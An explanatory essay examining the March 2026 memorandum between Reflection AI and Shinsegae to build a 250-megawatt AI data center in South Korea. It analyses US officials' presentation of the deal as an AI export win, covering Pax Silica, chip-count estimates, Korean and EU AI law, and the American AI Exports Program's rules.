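# The US State Department's Presentation of the Reflection AI–Shinsegae Data Center as an AI Export Success

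## What Reflection AI and Shinsegae agreed to build

On 16 March 2026, the American startup Reflection AI and the South Korean retail group Shinsegae signed a memorandum of understanding that states their intent to build a 250-megawatt artificial intelligence (AI) data center in South Korea. The Trump administration described the deal as a win for its program to export American AI, according to AFP's report in The Star, *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, welcomed it on X as an example of allies building AI infrastructure with America.

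An AI data center is one or more buildings full of processors that train AI models and run them for customers. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia leads the GPU market. The processors use so much electricity that the industry measures the size of data centers in megawatts. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, so The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* mistakenly refers to an "annual capacity of 250 megawatts". A center that drew 250 megawatts continuously would use about 2.2 terawatt-hours in a year.

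Two US departments are involved in the deal. The Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American AI technology to foreign buyers. The State Department leads Pax Silica, a partnership with allied countries on supply chains for AI and related technology. Helberg has championed the Korean project as part of that work.

### The AI stack, open weights and sovereign AI

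Engineers and officials often describe an AI service as a stack of layers. Chips and data centers are at the bottom, followed by the data a model learns from, the model itself, the security measures that protect both, and applications such as a shopping assistant in a supermarket's app. A "full-stack" offer covers every layer. Reflection and Shinsegae called their project full-stack because they plan to rent out computing power as a cloud service and sell AI tools tailored to each customer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae Group to Build Korea's Largest AI Data Center*.

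The models in this stack are to be open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind ChatGPT on servers it controls, and customers send their questions there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, so a bank or a ministry can download them, run the model in a data center of its choice and train it further on its own documents. DigitalToday's *Shinsegae Group kicks off two track AI strategy with agents and infrastructure* says that data is less likely to leak if it never passes through an outside server, which makes finance, healthcare and the public sector likely customers.

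Open weights are not quite open source, because a developer can publish the finished weights but keep back the training data and the code that produced them. Users can then run and alter the model, but they cannot reproduce it or check everything that went into it. Curry (2026), in *Nvidia-Backed Startup Plans Billion-Dollar AI Fortress in South Korea*, distinguished open weights from open source in this way for DeepSeek and Qwen, two popular families of Chinese models that he expected Reflection's to resemble.

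"Sovereign AI" is a looser term, meaning AI that a country can run and control itself. The Star explained that governments want it so they can depend less on foreign platforms and keep AI systems within local rules on matters such as privacy. Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, promised infrastructure that South Korea could "control, audit and evolve on its own terms". Open weights allow each of these to some degree. A Korean ministry with its own copy of a model can keep running it if the developer goes out of business, test it for as long as it likes, and retrain it for Korean purposes.

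Under the plan, the chips come from Nvidia, and the original models and much of the engineering come from Reflection, so a Korean operator would still depend on American companies for replacement chips and better models. The companies' wording is inconsistent on this point. In their joint press release, Reflection AI's *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (2026), they promised "fully sovereign" capabilities, and a few lines later that South Korea would keep "broad visibility" into the technology. Seeing into a system falls well short of controlling it, and people disagree about how much control sovereignty requires.

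### The two companies

Laskin, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, founded Reflection in February 2024 with Ioannis Antonoglou, now its chief technology officer. Antonoglou was one of the main developers of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. In October 2025 the company raised $2 billion from Nvidia and other investors at an $8 billion valuation, The Asia Business Daily reported. By the time of the Korean deal, according to a Financial Times report that DigitalToday summarized, Reflection was in talks to raise more money at a $20 billion valuation from backers including Nvidia and 1789 Capital, an investment firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

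Curry pointed out that, as of March 2026, Reflection had yet to publish an AI model of its own and was relying on its founders' reputation. Yet the companies said that Reflection's open-weight models would power the center. Shinsegae was therefore choosing Reflection for its founders' record elsewhere and its access to chips. Curry also noted that the funding looked circular, since Nvidia invests in an AI company that then fills a data center with Nvidia's chips.

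Shinsegae's experience is mostly outside computing. It belonged to the Samsung group until 1991, and its businesses now include department stores, discount retail, e-commerce, food and property development, according to MLex's *Reflection AI, Shinsegae partner to build large AI data center* (2026). It has also helped foreign brands such as Starbucks expand in South Korea. The group has some computing ventures, but the two listed in BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* are not comparable to a 250-megawatt data center. They are a private cloud service, which its technology subsidiary Shinsegae I&C launched in February 2026, and a planned AI platform for office staff.

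Flat retail sales gave Shinsegae a motive to look beyond retail. E-mart, its supermarket company, had sales of 28.97 trillion won in 2025, down 0.2 percent from the year before, although its operating profit recovered strongly to 322.5 billion won. Shinsegae's chairman, Chung Yong-jin, had been calling for a change of direction since the start of the year. The group also expects to use the technology in its own shops, which would make it Reflection's first customer in Korea as well as its landlord. *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant* (No Kyung-min, 2026) describes plans to apply the technology to inventory, delivery and the analysis of customers' shopping.

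In December 2025, Chung attended US Vice President JD Vance's Christmas dinner. Around the same time, Laskin visited Chung in Florida to propose working together. The Asia Business Daily reported that they discussed using Reflection's AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks without constant instruction) in Shinsegae's main businesses. The memorandum followed about three months later.

### What the companies announced, and what newspapers added

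The signing took place in San Francisco, at a National AI Center that the Commerce Department had opened the same day. *신세계, 미국 정부 AI 수출 1호..국내 최대 규모 AI 데이터 센터 건립* (Choi Ae-ri, 2026) reported that the center is to oversee the export program. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came over from the opening and promised to actively support the project.

Under the announced plan, Reflection would supply the chips, models and engineering, while Shinsegae would supply the building, land, electricity, permits and financing. The companies intend to form a joint venture by the end of 2026 and to build the data center in phases, adding power capacity as they go. Its customers would be Korean businesses and government agencies.

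Shinsegae's responsibilities on this list include most of what usually delays a data center. A developer can order chips from abroad, but it also needs land with a strong enough grid connection and building approval from local officials. Shinsegae planned to consult the relevant agencies and local governments only after setting up the joint venture, according to DigitalToday's *Shinsegae to build South Korea's largest AI data centre*. The companies nevertheless announced that both the American and Korean governments supported the agreement, without explaining what form the Korean support took.

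Parts of Reflection's role were also undecided. Shinsegae said that Reflection had arranged for Nvidia to supply the GPUs and that this made so large a center possible, but the companies did not disclose the number of chips, the model or a delivery date. Reports also differed on who would run the center. The Asia Business Daily said the companies would build and operate it jointly, whereas DigitalToday said Reflection alone would design and operate it. A month after the signing, DigitalToday's *Shinsegae Group pushes retail AI innovation with Reflection AI, halts OpenAI talks* reported that the companies still expected their discussions on a business model for building and operating the center to "become more concrete".

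All the cost figures come from press reports. According to DigitalToday's summary, The Wall Street Journal reported that the project would be worth billions of dollars and that Reflection planned models for the Korean language and Korean culture. In its own later reporting, DigitalToday put the investment at 10 trillion won or more and said construction would start before 2030. At the exchange rate Korean newspapers used that month, about 1,500 won to the dollar, 10 trillion won is about $6.7 billion. It is also about 31 times E-mart's operating profit for 2025, which gives some idea of how much Shinsegae took on when it agreed to arrange the financing.

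The cost of a rival project is a reason to read "10 trillion won or more" as a minimum. In July 2026 the Korean internet company Naver announced that it would expand an AI data center in the city of Sejong to 200 megawatts. The investment firm Brookfield signed a nonbinding term sheet to provide up to $9 billion, and Naver is to pay whatever the project needs beyond that, according to Nvidia (2026). At $9 billion for 200 megawatts, or $45 million per megawatt, 250 megawatts would cost more than $11 billion. The comparison is rough, because chips of different generations differ in price and Naver already has a site.

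Shinsegae also announced that the center would be the largest AI data center in South Korea, ahead of every existing or planned one. BizHanKook confirmed that 250 megawatts far exceeded other recent projects, such as a 60-megawatt center that Samsung SDS had announced for Gumi and a 40-megawatt one in Ansan. But it also noted that Naver planned to expand its Sejong site to a total of 270 megawatts, which made Shinsegae's claim doubtful from the start. In November 2026, the conglomerate GS Group broke ground on a 1.2-gigawatt AI data center in Donghae, nearly five times the size of Shinsegae's, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026).

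### What a memorandum commits the companies to

A memorandum of understanding records what the signatories intend to do. It sometimes includes a few binding clauses, for instance on confidentiality, but it usually does not oblige anyone to build or to pay. Those obligations come later, in separate contracts. A project like this one would need a joint venture agreement that fixes how much money each partner puts in, a purchase or lease of land, a contract for electricity, loan agreements and an order for chips. If Shinsegae failed to find a site, an ordinary memorandum would give Reflection no claim to a data center.

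The companies did not announce any of those contracts in March 2026, nor did they name a site, price or construction start date. *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington* (Lee, 2026) reported that in September they were still working on the joint venture and the choice of a site.

Naver's expansion also began with a nonbinding document, and Nvidia made its $1 billion investment in Naver conditional on Naver finding at least $9 billion in committed financing. Unlike Reflection AI and Shinsegae, however, Naver could name its site, its lender and a completion date of 2028. The phrase "agreed to build", used in much of the press coverage, is therefore too strong. In San Francisco, the two companies agreed to try to build the data center and agreed on each company's role.

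### How many chips 250 megawatts could run

The power figure does allow a rough estimate of the number of chips. Some of the electricity that enters a data center goes to cooling and to losses in the power equipment. Assume that the center draws 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches its computers. Of the 250 megawatts, the computers then get

250 ÷ 1.25 = 200 megawatts.

Nvidia's large systems come in racks, tall cabinets that each hold 72 GPUs. Nvidia gives a power draw of about 120 kilowatts for one such rack, the DGX GB200, in its technical documentation. For the later GB300 rack, ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* cites a typical range of 132 to 140 kilowatts. With 130 kilowatts as a middling value, the sum is

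200,000 kilowatts ÷ 130 kilowatts ≈ 1,540 racks, and 1,540 × 72 ≈ 110,000 chips.

The 250-megawatt figure is the weakest input. The companies did not say whether it means the total power supply or only the computers' load. Shinsegae's Korean term, "power capacity", more likely means the total, but it could mean either. The two can differ widely. BizHanKook reported that one data center in Yongin has a supply of 100 megawatts for a computing load of 64, a ratio of 1.56, though part of that difference may be spare capacity rather than cooling.

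The choice of chip matters just as much. A center that opens near the end of the decade is unlikely to use 2025 racks. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack also holds 72 GPUs but draws about 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*.

| Assumptions | Racks | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW in total, overhead 1.25, racks of 130 kW | 1,540 | 110,000 |
| 250 MW in total, overhead 1.56, racks of 130 kW | 1,230 | 89,000 |
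| 250 MW for the computers alone, racks of 130 kW | 1,920 | 138,000 |
| 250 MW in total, overhead 1.25, Vera Rubin racks of 190–230 kW | 870–1,050 | 63,000–76,000 |

These counts are all somewhat high, because storage and networking equipment outside the racks also needs power. Each of the newer chips in the last row does more computing, so a lower count there does not mean a less powerful data center.

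Naver's 200-megawatt project is planned to hold around 100,000 Nvidia GPUs of the two latest generations, according to Telecompaper's *Naver, Brookfield and Nvidia expand GAK Sejong AI factory to 200 MW*. At the same density of 500 GPUs per megawatt, a 250-megawatt center would hold 125,000. So 110,000 is a reasonable estimate for the full build, give or take a few tens of thousands.

That would be a large number of chips for South Korea. In October 2025, the Korean government and several of the country's biggest companies announced plans to add more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs in total, including over 50,000 for Samsung, according to Nvidia (2025). A finished Reflection–Shinsegae center could hold twice as many as Samsung planned. The first phase would be much smaller, though the companies have not said how small. Naver's first phase was 55 megawatts, and a Shinsegae phase of that size would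 hold about 24,000 chips, based on the calculation in the first row of the table.

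## What US officials said, and the argument behind it

In its report in The Star, AFP quoted Helberg's post on X, in which he predicted that countries now building AI infrastructure would "define the future of AI governance". He concluded that "America's job is to make sure our allies are building it with us." AI governance means the laws, technical standards, contracts and habits that determine how people build and use AI.

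In these two sentences, Helberg wrote about alliances and who will set the rules for AI, whereas the administration claimed a win for its AI export program. He gave no sales figure and did not mention the program, so his case for the data center depends mostly on whether building infrastructure gives a country a say in how AI is governed.

### Official statements from February to September 2026

Commerce Secretary Lutnick contributed mainly by attending the signing in San Francisco, which The Korea Times took as a sign of Washington's support. He also promised support, but as DigitalToday reported it, the promise included no loan, permit or order for computing power.

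Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had explained the purpose of the export program a month earlier at an AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told foreign governments that no country could realistically build every layer of AI by itself. He advised them to adopt the best available technology at once while their own companies caught up. He said American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure for them: "They build it; it's yours." The Shinsegae project, with its Korean landlord and American engineering, is close to what he described.

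Helberg praised the project again on 3 September 2026, when Shinsegae's chairman, Chung Yong-jin, came to Washington for the launch of Foundry School, a State Department training program. Vice President JD Vance and the State Department had invited him. *Shinsegae chief joins US-led AI supply chain push* (Kan, 2026) reports that Helberg called the partnership an important milestone in US–South Korean cooperation in advanced industries, and Chung a strong partner in building trusted AI supply chains among allies. Kan's source for these remarks was Shinsegae, so this is the company's own account of what Helberg said.

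Accounts from March and September also attribute the project to different programs. In March, the Korea Times described it as the first partnership under the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program. In September, Kan described it as the first initiative under a State Department program to spread trusted AI abroad. The two programs are separate and have different aims, but reporters may have confused them because officials from both departments had publicly praised the project.

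### What official praise is evidence of

These statements are good evidence of how the US government wants the deal to be seen. Helberg presented it in March as an ally building alongside America, and in September as part of a trusted supply chain. But the statements are weak evidence about the project itself, because Helberg and Lutnick risked little by praising a plan, and everyone involved gained from the others' praise. The companies advertised the support of two governments in Reflection AI's 16 March press release, Shinsegae passed Helberg's compliments on to newspapers, and the officials had a Korean partner to point to.

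Showing that Washington caused the deal would require more specific evidence, such as a license that officials granted, a loan they arranged or a partner they introduced. The reported origins of the deal point mostly to the companies, since Laskin went to Florida to propose working together. Chung attended Vance's Christmas dinner around the same time, and the State Department launched its supply-chain partnership, Pax Silica, that same month. The timing may suggest that Washington played a role, but it would look the same if the two companies had found each other and then sought political backing.

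Helberg's own view of government makes the question harder to settle. In a January talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published as *Pax Silica* (2026), he said that governments can remove hurdles and create incentives, but "the private sector is in the driver's seat". If he is right, officials will often influence a deal in ways that leave little trace, and they will also be able to take credit for deals that would have happened anyway.

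Praise might still help the project. Lutnick's presence could reassure a lender worried about American export policy that Washington would allow the chip exports. But Reflection already claimed to have arranged a supply of chips. The project lacked land, a grid connection, permits and money, and most of those depend on Korean officials and banks.

### How building infrastructure could shape governance

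Helberg's prediction is not obvious, because the people who build something usually don't govern it. A construction company that puts up a hospital, for example, gets no say over medical law. The prediction holds only if the people who build AI infrastructure make choices that bind later users, which they could do in several ways.

Engineers settle some questions long before legislators consider them, such as what a model records about its own activity, how an AI agent identifies itself to a bank's computer, and which tests a system must pass before release. Once enough companies have written software around those decisions, a newcomer has to follow them or persuade everyone to change. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help industry develop such standards. A large Korean data center running American models would give Korean programmers a reason to adopt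 those standards. This particular center would probably have little effect, though, because its chips would come from Nvidia, which already leads the market, and customers could move an open-weight model to another data center if they disliked how this one worked.

Sellers can also attach security conditions. Helberg acknowledged at the Hudson Institute that exporting technology gains America market share but also gives more people access to what gives it an edge. His answer was to export widely, with safeguards to keep "entities of concern" away from the technology. He described the approach to partners as "trust but verify" and said that Washington was asking them to meet specific and fairly strict standards. If a Korean operator had to screen everyone who rents its chips and report suspicious customers to an American agency, it would be applying American rules on Korean soil, even if the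 Korean parliament had never voted on them. Neither company has announced such a condition for the Shinsegae center.

Control of supply gives a government more direct power. American export law still applies to an advanced chip after it is sold, so a Korean owner may need permission from Washington to resell it to a third country. A data center also needs replacement parts and, after some years, new chips. Washington has changed such controls before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Pax Silica's members instead promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full AI stack. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this a "volte-face" and noted that the promise had no licensing requirements attached yet.

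This reversal changed less for South Korea than for India, which Kratsios said the old rule had placed in a second tier. South Korea was one of 18 allies that the rule exempted from the caps, so it could have bought the chips for a 250-megawatt center under either policy. It also has some power over the chip supply, because Samsung and SK hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need and Nvidia could not easily replace them. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, argues that South Korea and Japan matter to AI governance elsewhere because they sit at such chokepoints.

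The last route is habit. Helberg compared the AI market to an app store, where customers want the store with the most apps and developers want the store with the most customers. "We want everyone on the American stack", he said, because excellent technology that no one uses will not win the race. If Korean students learn on American models and Korean companies train their staff on them, American assumptions about privacy or acceptable content may come to seem normal. Kratsios said that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States, which suggests the process is well advanced. This partly supports Helberg's view of market share, but most of those people began using the platforms without an American-designed data center in their own country.

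### From the prediction to the policy

Even if Helberg is right that the countries that build AI infrastructure will define AI governance, his policy needs a further premise. His prediction would give South Korea a reason to build data centers with whichever suppliers serve it best, but America has a reason to take part only if doing so gives it some influence over the result or keeps a rival out.

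American officials have been inconsistent about whether they want influence. At the Hudson Institute, Helberg said America must make American-led systems "the global default". But in New Delhi, Kratsios said America was not trying to impose global standards or lock customers in to its suppliers. He said AI governance "must be local" and the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", and he listed "sovereign policies" among the things partner countries should control. The more control Koreans have over the Shinsegae center, the less America can shape Korean governance through it. If Washington keeps real influence over the center, Koreans will have less sovereignty over it than the companies suggested.

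Keeping China out is a more consistent goal. America would benefit from a Korean data center without Chinese equipment even if Koreans made every later decision about how to run it. Helberg could sincerely support Korean sovereignty and still count the project as a gain for the United States. This argument depends on how likely South Korea would otherwise have been to buy Chinese equipment.

### Korean and European law as a test

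South Korea is a good place to test the prediction because its general AI law predates the Shinsegae data center. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, less than two months before the signing in San Francisco. Companies covered by the Act must tell people when a service uses generative AI and label its output. Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Companies that offer these systems must manage the risks, keep a person in charge and be ready to explain important results. Developers that train very large models must also assess and reduce the models' risks.

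Korean legislators gained power over AI companies by passing the Act, without building anything. The duties it imposes do not depend on who supplied the chips or designed the building, and would be the same if the servers came from Huawei. If Reflection's model went into service at the center, Reflection would have duties as its developer, and the joint venture would have duties as the company offering it to customers. A Korean lender that built a loan-approval service on the model would have the duties that apply to high-impact AI. The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, so Reflection could not avoid it by running the model in Texas.

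Japan and South Korea are both close American allies that buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers, yet they have different AI laws, which is also hard to explain if infrastructure decides governance. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets national goals, creates a strategy office under the prime minister, and leaves the details to ministry guidance, according to IGCC. South Korea imposed legal duties on companies.

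The European Union is a harder case for Helberg. Its AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and covers companies that put AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. To offer a future open-weight model in Europe, Reflection would generally have to publish a summary of the model's training material, information that developers of open-weight models can otherwise withhold. The most serious breaches of the Act carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

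Helberg considers the Act a disaster. At the Hudson Institute he said it would practically ensure that Europe never has an AI industry, and he complained about how much the EU regulates in general: "It's their biggest export". He meant this as a criticism, but it is also evidence against his prediction. If a region with few leading AI companies can export its rules, countries can shape AI governance without leading in infrastructure. South Korea's law supports this, since its category of high-impact AI closely resembles the EU's earlier "high-risk" category.

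Another argument against the prediction starts from the fact that even the engineers who train a large AI model cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that this shifts authority from technical explanation to institutions that certify, audit and demand disclosure. The paper studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which it calls swing states, and argues that such countries gain influence by delaying commitments, aligning with larger powers on only some matters, and mediating between rival sets of rules. All three methods work best for a country that has not committed to one side, so they are hard to reconcile with Helberg's wish that allies build with America.

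### The best reply on Helberg's behalf

A defender of Helberg's view can accept that any state may regulate a data center on its territory and still argue that legal authority is worth little without practical power, much of which comes from infrastructure.

The penalties in the AI Basic Act illustrate this. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 at the March 2026 exchange rate, and the Korean government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The reported cost of the Shinsegae center, 10 trillion won, is more than 300,000 times the maximum fine. A company that would lose money by complying could treat such a fine as a minor expense. The government could make a stronger threat, such as shutting a service down, but if hospitals and ministries had come to depend on the service, closing it would hurt them too, and the operator would know that.

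South Korea has met this problem before, when Google and Apple limited the effect of a law on their app stores. In 2021 it became the first country to stop the two companies from forcing app developers to use the companies' own payment systems. Both then allowed other payment systems but charged developers commissions of up to 26 percent on those sales too, so most developers had little reason to switch.

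A supplier's government can also bargain over laws in the buyer's country. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet on trade, South Korea and the United States committed to ensuring that laws on digital services, including rules for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. Korean legislators can still regulate these companies, but they now have to consider how Washington would react.

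Infrastructure can also strengthen the host country's position. To test a model thoroughly, officials need access to its weights and enough chips to run it many thousands of times. South Korea's AI Safety Institute could do that work at a domestic data center with open-weight models. With a closed model on a foreign server, it could run only the tests the developer allowed. This may be the best argument for Helberg's prediction, but it supports building in South Korea regardless of who the foreign partner is. Korean officials could study an open-weight Chinese model in the same way.

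The reply shows that laws don't settle everything, but it does not justify the prediction as Helberg worded it, because European and Korean legislators have already defined part of AI governance without leading in chips or models. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that builders influence how much a law can achieve and how hard it is to enforce. If so, a 250-megawatt center would give its owners and suppliers some bargaining power with the Korean government. The amount would depend on how many customers came to rely on the center, which had none in 2026.

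### Pax Silica

Helberg pursues his wish for allies to build with America through Pax Silica, a partnership he launched in Washington on 12 December 2025 and has run since. The name combines *Pax Romana*, the long peace under the Roman Empire, with silica, the mineral from which manufacturers obtain silicon for chips. According to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), Helberg told the Financial Times that no existing group of countries was designed for the partnership's purpose, and he considered forums such as the G7 and G20 too broad.

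Members sign a declaration of about a page, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprinted in full. They agree that reliable supply chains are indispensable to their economic security, and they encourage partnerships at every stage of the technology supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips and factories to AI models and software. They also promise to address dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices to drive out competitors) and to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology. The text does not mention China, but "state-backed overcapacity" and "coercive dependencies" almost certainly refer mainly to it. Helberg told his Hudson audience that he was pursuing "an America strategy" and not a China strategy. Banjo (2026), in *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group*, described the members as trying to counter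 China's influence in minerals, technology and AI.

The Shinsegae project, a Korean data center with American chips and models, would serve two aims of the declaration. The signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full stack of AI technology, and that they seek to use only trusted networks and data centers that are free from the control of countries or organizations "of concern". But the declaration does not bind South Korea to the project, and the memorandum does not bind Shinsegae. The declaration's verbs throughout are "encourage", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend", and it contains no budget, no deadlines and no penalty for a member that buys elsewhere.

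South Korea was one of the seven original signatories, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. It matters to the group mainly because of what it makes. Helberg said that the members together had about 76 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, a share they could hardly reach without Samsung and SK hynix. He imagined a typical supply chain in which minerals from Africa pass through South Korean refineries on their way to Nvidia and Apple. South Korea supplies American companies in that example, whereas it buys from them in the Shinsegae deal.

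#### New members and a statement on regulation

The partnership grew quickly in 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January and India in February, and by May the State Department was preparing to announce Norway as the fifteenth member. Ten more signed at a June summit in Washington, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Italy joined on 4 August (MLex, *US welcomes Italy into Pax Silica supply chain initiative*, 2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories that month. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. He noted that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico and that critics find it nonbinding, unfocused and centered on the United States, though he rated it more highly than they do.

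In January, Helberg told his Hudson audience that Washington and Brussels "deeply diverge" on AI and software and agree mainly on economic security. The European Commission later signed the Pax Silica declaration for the European Union without giving up the AI Act, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". Members can therefore keep the kind of AI law that Helberg most dislikes, which limits what the United States can expect the partnership to achieve on governance.

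The State Department has also tried to influence regulation more directly than by building data centers. On the sidelines of the June summit, 35 countries and other economies signed a separate statement on AI, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-innovation" rules and aim for "a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI. India had accepted similar language in a bilateral statement in February. Helberg said both countries had pledged to "adopt and mainstream" such regulation, in a post on X quoted in Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation*.

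These pledges are as loose as the declaration. A government could sign one and still enforce a strict law that it considered good for innovation. But the pledges suggest that the State Department does not rely on infrastructure alone to shape governance, since Helberg would have less need to ask governments for promises about their laws if building data centers were enough to define the rules.

#### The Foundry School and the Panama pilot

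Helberg announced the Foundry School at the June summit. The State Department set it up with Stanford University to train entrepreneurs, engineers and manufacturing leaders from the Pax Silica economies, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). When the school launched in September, Stanford was developing a curriculum for American and foreign trainees, and the State Department was working with Congress to bring in people from partner countries. Jamison (2026) reported in *Foundry School to Address Skilled Worker Gap in US Manufacturing* that the school is a response to an estimated need for 3.8 million skilled workers by 2033.

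Chung was an unusual guest at such an event. Lee reported that the executives present included the heads of Micron, which makes memory chips, and Applied Materials, which makes the machines that chip factories use. Both companies need workers of the kind the school is supposed to train. Shinsegae, by contrast, runs supermarkets and department stores, and its planned data center would house finished chips. Laskin, who also attended, told a panel that his company's work with Shinsegae was an example of how America and its allies can cooperate in practice. Chung was probably useful to the hosts because the partnership was built on declarations and needed examples, and the Korean project was a large one with a willing chairman.

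The program's own spending goes to less visible work. On 12 August the State Department announced that it was seeking to commit up to $50 million to a digital system that would verify the origin of chips, minerals and AI equipment and speed them through customs. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that a pilot will start with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and that the department would extend it to other partners if it goes well. The full $50 million is less than 1 percent of the reported cost of the Shinsegae center, and because it is for shipping, it would not help Shinsegae buy land or electricity.

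### Supply chains at State, exports at Commerce

In his talk at the Hudson Institute, Helberg explained how he thinks the two departments' work fits together. He said the United States has to win three races at once: inventing the best AI, spreading it through the world's markets, and securing the supplies that the other two depend on. He wanted Pax Silica to contribute to all three, but when he listed its projects, he named two main categories, industrial capacity (such as factories, refineries and chip plants) and logistics. He talked about both again when the moderator asked what success would look like in six months or a year. He said elsewhere in the talk that America must compete for data centers abroad, but a Korean cloud service belongs to neither of his main categories.

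It fits the Commerce Department's task much better. The American AI Exports Program exists to get foreign customers to adopt American AI, and in New Delhi Kratsios described its purpose almost entirely in terms of what buyers need, including financing, technical help and a role for their own companies.

| | Pax Silica | American AI Exports Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | State | Commerce |
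| Main aim | Secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and equipment | Foreign adoption of American AI |
| Who takes part | Governments that sign a declaration | Companies that offer packages of AI technology |
| Usual direction of trade | From partner countries to American manufacturers and technology companies | From American companies to foreign customers |
| Sign of progress | Less dependence on a single supplier, faster shipments | Foreign customers that buy and use American AI |

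The two aims can support each other. South Korea may be more willing to coordinate its chip policy with Washington if it also gets reliable access to American AI, and the members of Pax Silica promised each other roughly that exchange. The June 2026 statement links the programs more closely, since its signatories plan to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to other countries. Korean companies could then help sell American technology as well as buy it.

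The aims can also conflict. Every advanced chip that Nvidia sends to a Korean retailer's data center is one that an American company cannot use, and in January Helberg warned that insecure supply chains could lead to chip shortages in the United States. An official worried about supply would want to know how many chips there are to spare before welcoming the Korean order, even though it promotes exports.

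The State Department had no formal status to give Shinsegae and Reflection's project. Only governments can join Pax Silica, and companies can only serve as examples of its work. The Commerce Department's program does admit companies' proposals, but a signing ceremony or a cabinet secretary's promise is not enough. The Commerce Secretary has to approve a proposal in a formal decision called a designation.

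## What the export program's rules say, and how the deal measures against them

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025 by signing Executive Order 14320. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is only three pages long. The Commerce Department published its detailed rules in April 2026, after Reflection and Shinsegae had signed their memorandum. Newspapers nevertheless described the Korean project as the program's first deal.

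### Who decides under the executive order

Trump's stated policy is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". He also wanted other countries to adopt American AI standards and "governance models". This second aim is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's assurance in New Delhi that America was not trying to impose global standards. It is much closer to Helberg's view.

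Under the order, the Commerce Secretary invites proposals from consortia (teams of companies) and designates the ones he selects as "priority AI export packages". Before he decides, he must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, could therefore recommend a Korean data center to Commerce but could not admit it to the program.

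The State Department still has a large role. Trump's order makes the Secretary of State responsible for a single government strategy to promote American AI exports, and for bringing diplomatic and financial support to the packages that Commerce selects. The Secretary also chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency committee that coordinates federal financing for those packages. So promoting a Korean data center is part of the department's job, even if the project fits poorly with Pax Silica's focus on supplies.

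The financing would come from existing agencies. The order cites the laws behind the Export-Import Bank, which supports American exports with loans and guarantees; the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad and insures against political risk; and the Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies. Trump did not give the program its own budget.

### How Commerce filled in the rules

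Commerce launched the program in October 2025 with a request for information, a notice agencies use to get public advice before settling their rules. In the notice, published in the Federal Register late that month, the department's International Trade Administration said that it had established the program, and it asked 28 questions, including whether every consortium should have a lead company, when foreign companies should be able to join, and whether more or fewer consortia would be better. It received 238 comments. At the end of 2025, the program existed but did not yet have criteria or an application form for companies that wanted to join.

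In February 2026, Kratsios partly answered the question about foreign companies by announcing a National Champions Initiative in New Delhi. Under the initiative, Commerce would include partner countries' leading AI companies in American packages customized for those countries, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

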